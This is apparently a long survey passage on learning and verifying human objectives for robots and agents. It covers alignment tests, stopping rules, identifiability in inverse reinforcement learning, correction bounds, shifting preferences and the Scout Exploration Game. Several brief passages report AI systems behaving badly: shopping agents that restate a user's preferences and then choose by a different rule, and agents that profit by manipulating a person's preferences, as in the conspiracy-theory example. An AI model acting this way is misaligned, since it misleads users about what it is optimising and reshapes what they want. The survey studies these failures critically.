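Language-model researchers face a similar problem with *reward models*, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that some accurate reward models generalise poorly because their training checks only whether they pick the right answer, so they can pick it for the wrong reasons. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts from a bad response rather than a bad explanation. It traces the response to the training data behind it, removes that data's influence from the reward model and then retrains the language model.

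### A driving test for robots

A person may want to check a robot that they didn't train and can't correct. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test, with one short set of questions that can be given to any robot. A robot passes the exact test if and only if its behaviour from every starting state is the best possible under the person's reward function. An approximate test allows its behaviour to fall short of the best by up to ε.

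For an exact test, the person must know their own reward function. The robot must share the person's features and always act optimally for some weighted sum of them. The test then checks whether the robot's weights, which don't have to match the person's, would make it choose only actions that are best for the person.

In the cup task, a person with w = 0.65 who can choose among all four routes needs to ask the robot only two questions, "B or C?" and "B or D?". Only a robot with a w between 0.625 and 0.667 will prefer B both times. Like Brown and Niekum's teaching method, the algorithm removes redundancy, so it drops questions such as "A or B?" whose answers follow from the others. In one grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two questions remained.

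The robot must strictly prefer B, because a robot whose weights are all zero could give the right answers and then take any route.

The number of questions a person must ask depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one question is enough. If it can only state its reward at particular states, at most one question per feature is needed. If it can only compare trajectories, Brown and colleagues say the number of random comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the accuracy required, but they rely on the same halving argument as REVEALE.

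If the person can only watch what the robot does, no finite test can be exact, because an unreliable robot might happen to behave well throughout. A robot that makes a mistake 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 checks. The researchers therefore tried three ways of choosing states to check:

- Checking states where the best action is much better than the average one produced many redundant questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated.
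- Checking states along the demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's set-cover method would use for teaching was almost perfectly accurate, but required more computation.
- Checking one state for each non-redundant constraint on the weights needed few questions, but let more misaligned robots through.

All three can pass a bad robot, but none will fail a good one.

### When the person can't write down their reward function

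Brown and colleagues also built an approximate test that needs only the person's choices. The person answers questions selected for information gain. The algorithm then drops duplicates, redundant questions and any question where the two options seem to differ by less than ε. A robot passes if it answers the remaining questions the same way the person did.

In a driving task with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them contained only six of the person's 100 original questions. Accuracy improved little after the first 50 answers.

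The researchers then ran a small pilot with real preferences, using their own. The best test was 72% accurate on a set of reward functions chosen to be roughly half aligned, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The 72% is hard to interpret because the researchers decided whether a reward function was really aligned by judging whether one trajectory it produced seemed reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified". The figure is also the peak over several values of ε.

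Some of the questions may have been too strict, because questions that are good for learning about a person often compare two poor trajectories. A robot that would never choose either one can rank them differently from the person and still behave perfectly. Raising ε removed some of these questions and let more good robots pass, but raising it too far also let more bad ones pass.

Mahmud and colleagues object that this kind of test can detect a wrong reward function but not repair it, and that it can't check behaviour in new situations. The cup task illustrates the second objection. If only routes A, B and C are available, the person needs to ask only one question, "B or C?", and a robot with w = 0.9 will pass. When route D opens, the robot will take it, but the person, whose w is 0.65, won't want it to.

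Brown and colleagues partly answer this with a theorem about a test that needs only two queries, however many states there are, and covers every environment with the same states and reward function. The test rescales rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst otherwise.

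Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the person and the test allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay in an environment where the gamble has a 55% chance of success, and gamble in one where it has a 65% chance. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If the robot passes this test for every state, with an allowed error of ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, it will lose at most ε in any environment.

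The theorem doesn't give people a practical two-question test, because its conditions are demanding. The person must know the reward of every state and be able to build environments with any odds. The robot must be perfectly rational. Each "query" reveals the robot's choice in every state at once, so with 1,000 states the two queries contain 1,996 separate choices. The proof also fails for a robot that values all states equally, because it could pass by luck. The theorem is best read as showing that checking a known answer takes fewer queries than learning an unknown one. In the same setting, the number of queries needed for learning grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

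### When the agent judges that it has learned enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the decision to the robot, arguing that people often find it difficult to inspect a learned reward function. The robot can't calculate its true regret, because it doesn't know the true reward function, but it can estimate how bad its regret might be:

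1. It draws many reward functions from its belief.
2. For each one, it calculates the regret of its current plan, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour.
3. It sorts the results and finds the value that 95% of them fall below, adding a margin because it has drawn only a limited number.
4. It stops asking for demonstrations when that value is below a threshold set by the person.

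The cup robot can also apply this rule to choices. With routes A and B available and β = 5, one choice of B leaves a 7% probability that w is 0.2, which would make B the wrong route. A 95% standard allows only 5%. After a second choice of B, the probability is 1.2%, so the robot stops. But if the person misreads the display and picks A five times in a row, the robot will stop just as confidently on the wrong route.

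Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones in four simulated domains. One stops when the robot's plan hasn't changed for several demonstrations. A plan can stay the same just because the demonstrations are alike, so this rule was significantly less accurate at recognising when the robot was good enough. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the plan matches them. It was about as accurate as their rule but needed significantly more demonstrations. Older mathematical guarantees would have required at least 64,963 demonstrations even for a regret of 0.5.

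The rule's rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it chose where to get the next one.

Eleven people then taught robots in a grid world and a driving task, without knowing which rule was in use. The threshold was a regret of 0.3.

| | New rule | Unchanged plan | Held-out demonstrations |
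|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid world | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating of the result out of 5, grid world | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating of the result out of 5, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were significant in both tasks, while the differences in ratings were not. People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative examples, which would fit the evidence that many people adapt their demonstrations when they teach. Of the demonstrations people gave, 14% were suboptimal in the grid world and 8% in driving.

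This is the best evidence here that a stopping rule works with real people, but the rule assumes the robot has the right features. A robot with no feature for tilt could become 95% confident that its regret is low and still spill the coffee. A person asked to approve its objective might notice that tilt is missing, but would have trouble judging how much uncertainty remains about the weights. Using both checks therefore makes sense, with the robot asking for approval only after its estimate of regret is low enough. No study covered here has tested that combination.

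Neither check settles the matter permanently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that behavioural tests give no information about behaviour outside the situations they cover, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* concludes that alignment needs regular monitoring throughout a system's lifetime. The cup robot that stopped asking after two choices of B would have to start again as soon as route C opened. It still gives w = 0.5 a 27% probability, and for a person with that weight, continuing to take route B would now be worse than choosing a route at random.

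## When the estimate converges on the right objective

When people say that an agent's estimate has converged, they may mean that it has stopped changing, that it has reached the person's true reward function, or that the person now has an accurate idea of it. In the cup task, any one of these can be true while the other two are false. In all three cases below, the person's true w, the weight on closeness, is 0.8.

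| Case | Has the estimate stopped? | Is it right? | Does the person know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes more mistakes than the robot expects. After hundreds of choices between A and B, the robot settles near 0.53. It traces route B, and the person assumes it has learned 0.8. | Yes | No | No |
| The robot keeps a single best guess, and a push happens to bring it to 0.8. The person thinks it is still 0.5, and the next clumsy push moves it away again. | No | Yes | No |
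| The robot displays 0.5. The person reads the number correctly and is about to change it. | No | No | Yes |

For the person to know the estimate, the display also has to show the objective the agent actually acts on. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping agents that often restated a user's preferences faithfully and then chose by a different rule, so a user who checked only the restatement would have found nothing to correct. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol received two preferences, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, and only their order changed between conditions. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

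### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a perfect teacher with endless patience may leave the reward function undetermined. Rescaled rewards and the zero reward that Ng and Russell warned about are the simplest cases. A less obvious one is *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best behaviour stays the same if every step earns an extra

γ × Υ(next state) − Υ(current state)

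where γ is the discount factor and Υ can be any function that gives each state a score. Suppose γ is 1, and Υ is 5 near the laptop and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 5 points for approaching the laptop and loses 5 for leaving it, so every route that starts and ends elsewhere keeps its old total. The robot behaves exactly as before, but a person who saw only the 5 points for approaching would think it wanted to be near the laptop.

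Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much stays open when the person chooses noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, and the robot has watched long enough to know how often they take each action in each state. For any function v that gives each state a value, exactly one reward function explains the behaviour:

reward = λ × log(probability of the action) + v(current state) − γ × expected v(next state)

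Here λ measures how noisy the person's choices are, and v is the total reward the person can expect from a state onwards. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The person's behaviour supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 are the values of v, and behaviour gives no information about them. For example, watching someone walk to a café every morning doesn't show whether they enjoy the walk or want the coffee.

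### Changing the situation

If someone who walks to a café still takes the walk after the café closes, they probably enjoy it. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot sees people with the same reward function act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, at most one reward function fits both sets of behaviour, apart from an added constant that affects nothing. If the environments are nearly alike, though, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that researchers can check in advance to tell whether observing a given set of experts is enough to identify the reward, including when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

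A reward function can be the only one that fits and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies two experts who discount the future by unknown amounts. In a toy problem, every pair of discount factors tested produced exactly one reward function that explained both experts. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the robot choose the tasks. The person's general preferences stay the same, and each task adds a known reward. In every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The robot attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying, so the person's decision shows whether the state's value is above or below a threshold the robot chose. If values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each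 one to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. But each demonstration has to show what the person would do in every state, and few robots can set rewards at will. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a robot that can only pick from a fixed list of environments. Picking the most informative one each time comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible selection.

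Most robots have to take tasks as they come. In the version that Amin and colleagues propose for this, the robot suggests a behaviour, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the suggestion falls short by more than ε. Their proof limits the total number of such mistakes to

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of features. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 101 mistakes for three features and 1,064 for ten. Those figures are for the worst possible sequence of tasks, and a companion theorem shows that in such a sequence some growth with d is unavoidable.

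This guarantee covers the robot's behaviour, but the robot may never learn the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, the robot can copy a single demonstration for years without knowing the reason for it. The limit also allows mistakes to happen at any time, so the robot could work for a decade without one and then make one on its first unfamiliar task.

A display can reveal that mistake earlier if it shows what the robot would do in situations where the remaining reward functions disagree. The robot can also ask about values that behaviour doesn't determine, such as how much better one situation is than another. In the analysis by Cao and colleagues, exact answers for every state would fully determine the reward function. People can't give exact answers, but rough ones would still rule out some candidates. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement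 learning has the same problem if the person and robot only ever share one environment.

### A limit on the number of corrections

The robot that Xie and colleagues built to learn a safety limit from directions such as "left" comes with a maximum number of corrections. It starts with a box containing every set of weights it considers possible, and then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining candidates and acts on the weights at its centre.
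2. The person gives a direction.
3. The robot removes every candidate under which that direction would have made its plan worse, counting both the task and the distance from the safety limit. It also removes every candidate under which it had already crossed the limit.
4. It finds the new centre.

The first of these cuts always passes through the weights the robot was using. Because those weights are central, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights. This holds whichever direction the person gives, whereas the halving argument for ranked explanations needs random pairs. The maximum number of corrections is

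K = ln(volume of target / volume of box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

rounded up, where the target is a small ball of weights that the person would accept. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, a box 8 units wide and a target of radius 0.02, the formula gives 16. (The paper reports 17.28, apparently because the calculation leaves out a factor of π.) Over 50 runs, the robot needed 11.8 corrections on average. With ten weights and the same width and radius, the maximum would be 560, so the guarantee is much less comforting for a robot with many features.

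The proof assumes that the box contains the target and that the person's corrections point, on average, in a direction that is better under every set of weights in the target. The person must also step in before the robot crosses the limit. Their idea of what is safe may vary between corrections, but it must always include the same target. Nobody knows the size of the target in advance, so the designers have to guess it.

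When the right weights lie outside the box, the cuts squeeze the remaining candidates against one of its sides. The robot therefore reports a failure if its final weights are very close to a side. Xie and colleagues tested this with a box that was too narrow, going up to only 0.8 when the true weight was 1, and the robot stopped after seven corrections. This test did not cover a missing feature. The proof assumes that the right weights exist, even if they are outside the box. When a feature is missing, there may be no right weights anywhere, and the robot might finish in the middle of the box without any warning.

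Fifteen people tried the method. In two simulation games, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, with an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84.0% of trials and needed about 7 corrections. Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. One person pressed "up" by mistake at the start of a drone trial and was never able to correct the flight.

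Even in the successful trials, the drone learned a limit that matched the gate's top edge and ignored the bottom one. Every target in the drone game was above the gate, so the drone always approached the top edge and people corrected it there. People were satisfied with the result, but the researchers expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate.

### How a missing feature produces confidence

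In the cup task, a missing feature can make the robot sure of a wrong w. Suppose that the wide turn on route B spills the coffee and the other routes don't. The person's true reward function is

reward = −(0.8 × closeness + 0.2 × time) − spill

where spill is 1 for route B and 0 otherwise. Route A is worth −0.74 to this person and route B −1.24, so with β = 5 they pick A 92% of the time. The robot has no measure of spilling and can explain a choice of A only by lowering w.

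| Choices of A in a row | Probability of w = 0.2 | Probability of w = 0.5 | Probability of w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | under 0.001% |

After five choices, the robot assigns a 97% probability to the person mainly wanting the coffee quickly, which satisfies the 95% stopping rule. When route C opens, the robot stays on route A and carries the cup right past the laptop. Route C would have been worth −0.38 to the person, compared with −0.74 for route A.

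Varying the routes doesn't correct the estimate. If the robot also asks the person to choose between A and C, they pick C 86% of the time, which is evidence for a high w, but their choices of A over B are stronger evidence against it. After about 20 rounds of both questions, the robot would typically be about 98% sure that w is 0.2. It could detect the error from the answers, because someone with w = 0.2 would pick C over A only 43% of the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the robot has to check separately whether the most probable one predicts the person's choices well.

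A person who sees an estimate of 0.2 for w can change it to 0.8. The robot then takes route B and spills the coffee, the person rejects route B, and the estimate falls again. This cycle never settles, but that is better than settling on 0.2, because the repeated reversals suggest that no value of w is right. Correcting the estimate helps only if the robot still accepts the correction when it is 97% confident in its estimate, and the deference objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives reasons to doubt that it would.

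### Letting people add the feature

The lasting remedy is to give the robot a feature that measures spilling. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and co-authors had people teach a missing feature by guiding the robot's arm from a position where the feature was strong to one where it was weak. For the cup robot, that could mean starting with the cup tipped over and slowly bringing it upright. The robot trains a neural network whose output falls along the path and adds that output to its list of features.

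Later methods let people name the feature in words, but adding features without ever removing any creates new problems. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested this by simulating five corrections in a row and changing the objects on the table between them. FLEX, which can also broaden or remove features, learned the intended reward function after one or two corrections and continued to do well on earlier and later scenes. The method that only adds features got worse as the corrections accumulated, partly because it had collected irrelevant features. People who tried the methods saw the intended trajectory next to the robot's own, but at home they would have to notice what was wrong without that comparison.

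A feature the robot already knows about can also mislead it if the person neglected that feature while teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already sorted its features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards its belief about the neglected ones and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and names the neglected features to focus on. Most of its uncertainty is now about those features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically favors questions about them.

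In simulation, this starting belief beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the new starting belief and the sentences each significantly improved the learned reward, and worked better together. But the method assumes that people who hear the sentence ignore every other feature when they answer. Someone who is asked to judge tilt but picks the route that avoids the laptop would teach the robot something false about tilt.

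### When the person's objective moves

All of these results treat the person's objective as fixed or nearly so. The guarantee by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues lets the preference change every round, but requires the whole sequence of changes to be settled before the interaction begins. They also prove fundamental limits on what any algorithm can achieve once preferences react to what has happened so far. These limits matter for a two-way exchange because people react to explanations.

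In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat a person's way of judging outcomes as part of the environment, so an agent's action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. In one example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores every later showing +100. An agent that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by his standard at the time, will therefore show the theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

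Sticking to Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob were already a believer when the agent arrived, the agent would work to keep Bob that way. The same approach can also change people. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

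| What the agent tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Their view at the end | Earlier objections to manipulation count for nothing |
| Their view at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| The views they would have had without the agent | The agent can't help them develop better ones |
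| Their view at each moment, with no influence allowed | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their immediate reaction only | Clickbait still works, and the agent can't plan |
| One view that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every view they could come to hold, compared with the agent doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

They find that every one of these either rewards undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

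The cup task shows how this could happen in an honest exchange. Leaving spilling aside, suppose the person starts with w = 0.8 and the robot estimates 0.5. In every round, the robot moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the person's w, and the person, who finds the robot's explanations sensible, moves w a quarter of the way towards the estimate. They meet at 0.65. The estimate has stopped moving, it equals what the person now wants, and the person knows what it is, so it has converged in every sense. With all four routes open, the robot takes route B, although the person originally wanted route D.

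That may not be a bad thing. Perhaps the robot pointed out how slow route D is, and the person sensibly reconsidered. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe manipulation or welcome influence, depending on the story that goes with it, so we can't tell from the formal model alone which one took place.

The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately try to bring people's stated preferences closer to the model of choice that the learning algorithm assumes. The researchers first taught participants the reward function of a delivery game, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to want. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has helped someone express a preference or has changed it.

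*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the work of Carroll and colleagues and argues that modelling how preferences change is not enough, because someone still has to decide which of a person's evolving preferences count. A cup robot could leave that decision to the person by saving the weights from the first session and alerting the person when their corrections had drifted far from those weights. But the alert would be just as likely to go off when the corrections had changed for a good reason, such as the person buying a sturdier laptop.

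Separating the two cases requires knowing what the person would have wanted without the robot, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. No single person can supply that comparison, but an experiment could, by showing the robot's estimate to only half of the participants and asking all of them again some weeks later what they want.

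## The Scout Exploration Game, a test of the full exchange with people

The Scout Exploration Game is an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with a human commander and three robot scouts. Some commanders received explanations and others didn't, so the experiment tests whether explanations help an agent learn a person's objective. It can't show whether explanations change what people want, because the researchers gave every commander a fixed objective.

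The scouts start in the bottom right corner of a map of 20 by 20 tiles and have to find a safe path to the top left. Each tile stays hidden until a scout gets close. They can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold. The goals conflict because, for example, a detour to pick up gold takes time.

Only the commander knows how much each goal counts. The weights are percentages that add up to 100, and there are seven possible sets. Four have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to everything except gold. The scouts start by giving every goal 25%.

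*Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, describes the commander's screen. It always shows the true weights, but the commander can't change them or send them to the scouts. The commander also can't steer the scouts, only accept or reject their plans. The researchers wanted to imitate missions in which people can't write their objective into the robots beforehand.

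### One round of the game

1. The scouts update their map and simulate a set of possible team plans. They choose the plan with the highest weighted total over the four goals, using their current weights.
2. Each scout proposes its part of the plan, with or without an explanation.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three proposals.
4. The scouts update their weights.
5. A scout whose proposal the commander accepted follows it as far as the map allows. A scout whose proposal the commander rejected makes a new plan with the new weights and sets off without asking again.

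The last rule prevents the commander from controlling the scouts' every move. If the scouts kept making proposals until the commander accepted one, the commander could direct them across the map without the scouts learning anything.

To interpret an answer, the scouts use the Boltzmann model to calculate P(accept), the probability that the commander accepts a proposal. They compare the weighted total for team plans that include the proposal with the total for team plans that leave it out. The scouts then move their weights in the direction that makes the commander's answer more likely. For a single proposal, this comes to

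change in weights = step size × (answer − P(accept)) × (progress with the proposal − progress without it)

where the answer is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and progress is a list of four numbers, one for each goal. Finally, the scouts adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 100%.

Suppose a scout proposes heading straight for the destination. Compared with the alternatives, this gains 0.6 on time, loses 0.1 each on devices and exploration, and makes no difference to gold. With equal weights the proposal is worth 0.1 more than the alternatives, so with β = 5 the scouts expect the commander to accept it with a probability of 0.62. A step size of 0.2 then gives:

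| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After acceptance | 28.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| After rejection | 18.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 26.2% |

A rejection changes the weights more than an acceptance does, because the scouts expected the commander to accept. It also raises the weights on all three other goals, since it doesn't show which of them the commander prefers.

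The scouts then take the second step of a teacher-aware learner. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and this step moves the weights further in the direction that separates the actual combination from a weighted average of all eight. The calculation needs the true weights, because a helpful commander gives the answers that bring the scouts closest to those weights, but the scouts substitute the result of their first step. If the commander gave a mistaken answer, the second step will therefore probably make the error larger.

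The scouts write their explanations by filling in templates with details of the plan and their current estimate. After every round, the commander rates how satisfying the latest message was, and a statistical model uses these ratings to track which kinds of template the commander currently finds useful. The scouts also shorten messages they have sent before. Satisfaction may be a poor measure of understanding. In Lee and co-authors' teaching experiment, people who had learned more did not rate their own understanding significantly higher.

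### Why the scouts propose their best plan

Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose their best current plan rather than the one that would gain the most information. The most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least sure about, and a commander who keeps seeing doubtful plans may conclude that the scouts are unreliable or may misread the scouts' priorities. The best current plan shows what the scouts believe. If all three scouts walk past suspicious devices on a mission mainly about bombs, the commander can see that something is wrong.

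Habibian and colleagues balanced the two aims in their robot's questions. The scouts' rule leaves out information gain, so the scouts can learn less from each answer. An answer they expect with 90% probability gives them at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an answer they can't predict. Four goals have 24 possible orders, so finding the right one takes about 4.6 bits, which two rounds of three unpredictable answers could in principle provide. The scouts still had the order partly wrong after about 16 rounds.

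No group in the experiment saw more informative proposals, so we can't tell from the study whether the choice was worth it. Commanders who saw only proposals became no better at judging the scouts' weights during the game (p = 0.776), which counts against the researchers' reasoning. On a half-hidden map with four competing goals, a plan apparently reveals much less about the objective behind it than the researchers had hoped.

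### What the explanations changed

The participants were psychology students from two Californian universities who played in a web browser. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw only the path each scout proposed. A second also got a brief explanation of the path's benefits, for example that it was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The third got the brief explanation and a fuller one, which gave the path's drawbacks as well as its benefits and described how the scouts' weights were changing. The scouts planned and learned the same way in every group, so explanations could affect their learning only through the commander's answers.

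The researchers measured both directions of the exchange. They compared the scouts' weights with the true weights, and every two rounds they asked commanders to set four sliders to what they thought the scouts' weights were. The scouts never saw the slider answers.

The score for both comparisons was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four goals make six pairs, and if there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

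| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' weights against the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent share of pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Did commanders get better at judging the scouts' weights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

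The scouts learned in every group, but significantly more when they gave explanations (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between brief and full explanations. Commanders who received full explanations, however, had the most accurate idea of the scouts' weights throughout the second half of the game. Brief explanations gave commanders a more accurate idea than proposals alone only at the end (p = 0.026).

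The advantage of full over brief explanations is less certain than the other results. Its p-values were between 0.019 and 0.031 at the three points in the game where the researchers found it, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and another 13 because their alignment scores were unusually high or low. This left 135 students, 45 in each group. Seven of the 13 were in the full-explanation group. Excluding extreme scores makes the groups look more consistent than they were, although the large difference between explanations and no explanations would probably remain if those scores were included.

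Full explanations also made the game almost ten minutes longer than brief ones did, but they didn't significantly improve what the scouts learned. If the aim is only to correct the scouts, the brief sentence looks like the better choice.

### How close the scouts came

The scouts' estimate levelled off after about a quarter of the game, or roughly four rounds, in the sense that its ranking of the goals stopped changing much. It was still far from the true weights. Even with full explanations, about one pair of goals in four was in the wrong order.

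Some of that shortfall may come from the measure. If the other three goals count equally in the mission without gold, scouts whose four weights all differ can't match that pattern exactly. The most they could score is 0.71 on the usual tie-adjusted version of the correlation.

The measure can also overstate accuracy because it ignores the sizes of the weights. If the true weights are 70, 15, 10 and 5%, an estimate of 28, 26, 24 and 22% scores a perfect 1. Scouts using that estimate would make long detours for goals the commander hardly cares about.

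The choice of proposals might explain why twelve more rounds brought so little improvement. Once their plans are good enough to accept, the scouts learn little from each acceptance because they already expected it. Commanders may also have accepted some plans simply because they trusted the scouts, and the scouts would have counted this as approval of their weights. The study did not test either possibility.

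### Whether commanders taught better because they understood the scouts

Yuan and colleagues argue that explanations helped commanders understand the scouts' estimate, and that this understanding led to better answers. The timing doesn't fit this account very well, because the scouts' learning already differed between the groups a quarter of the way through the game, but the researchers found differences in the commanders' understanding only from the halfway point. Full explanations then improved that understanding without improving the scouts' learning.

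A simpler account is that the brief explanation made the proposals easier to judge. A commander who sees only a blue line on a map has to work out what the path will achieve. If the explanation adds that the path is among the fastest available, the commander can compare this with the mission and answer correctly without knowing anything about the scouts' weights. The explanations are just as useful either way, but the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that people teach better when they can see an agent's estimate. A clearer test would tell one group what each plan achieves and another group the scouts' weights as well.

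The researchers suggest two reasons why full explanations didn't help the scouts more. Commanders may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail. Or, because there were only eight possible combinations of answers, they may have been able to find the best one without understanding the scouts in depth.

The second reason points to a limit of the whole design. A commander who knows that the scouts give time a weight of 40% when it should be 10% has no way to tell them. The screen already had sliders for guessing the scouts' weights, and letting commanders set the real weights the same way would have made a precise understanding useful. It would also have ended the game in one move, because these commanders could see the right numbers. People with preferences of their own don't have such numbers to copy, so editing the weights would help them less.

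Every group used the same update rule, so the experiment also can't show how much the teacher-aware step contributed. The game keeps a score, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance to later work.

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest successors each test only part of the exchange. Li and colleagues simulated the people, and Merker and colleagues built a robot that named a feature instead of justifying a plan. A 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, concludes that the effect of ongoing interaction on alignment is still not well understood.

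### Trust when nothing goes wrong, and when something does

Every five rounds, the commanders reported how confident they were in the scouts and how much they expected the scouts' actions to cause harm. Their answers did not differ significantly between the three groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to lose trust, with or without explanations.

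Explanations may matter more after a robot disappoints someone. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help immediately. Right after the refusal, trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over the rest of the mission when the robot had explained itself.

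### Whether adapting to the person helps the team

The scout experiment assumes that robots should adopt the commander's weights. A group at the University of Michigan and its partners tested whether adopting a person's weights improves trust and performance. In their game, a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and a recommendation system advises the soldier whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who enters without it loses five points of health if there is a threat. The person playing the soldier makes the decision based on how they weigh health against time, and no particular balance is correct.

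The system learns that balance with Bayesian IRL, but unlike the scouts it allows for trust:

P(follow the advice) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(choose that action anyway)

Suppose the system recommends the armoured robot. Without advice, a person in a hurry would choose it 30% of the time and a cautious person 90% of the time. If trust is 0.8, they will follow the advice 86% and 98% of the time, respectively, so following it is almost no evidence of caution. Refusing it is strong evidence of being in a hurry, because the hurried person refuses 14% of the time and the cautious person only 2%.

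*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared three systems. The first never learned the person's weights. The second learned them to predict what the person would do, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted the weights it learned. Twelve engineering students tried all three systems and trusted the third most.

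The larger follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), shows when this holds. In one experiment, with 30 people, the system started with the average preferences of similar students in an earlier study. In the other, with 24 people, it started with no information about their preferences. The performance score combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference each person stated beforehand.

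| | Never learns | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust from 0 to 1, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
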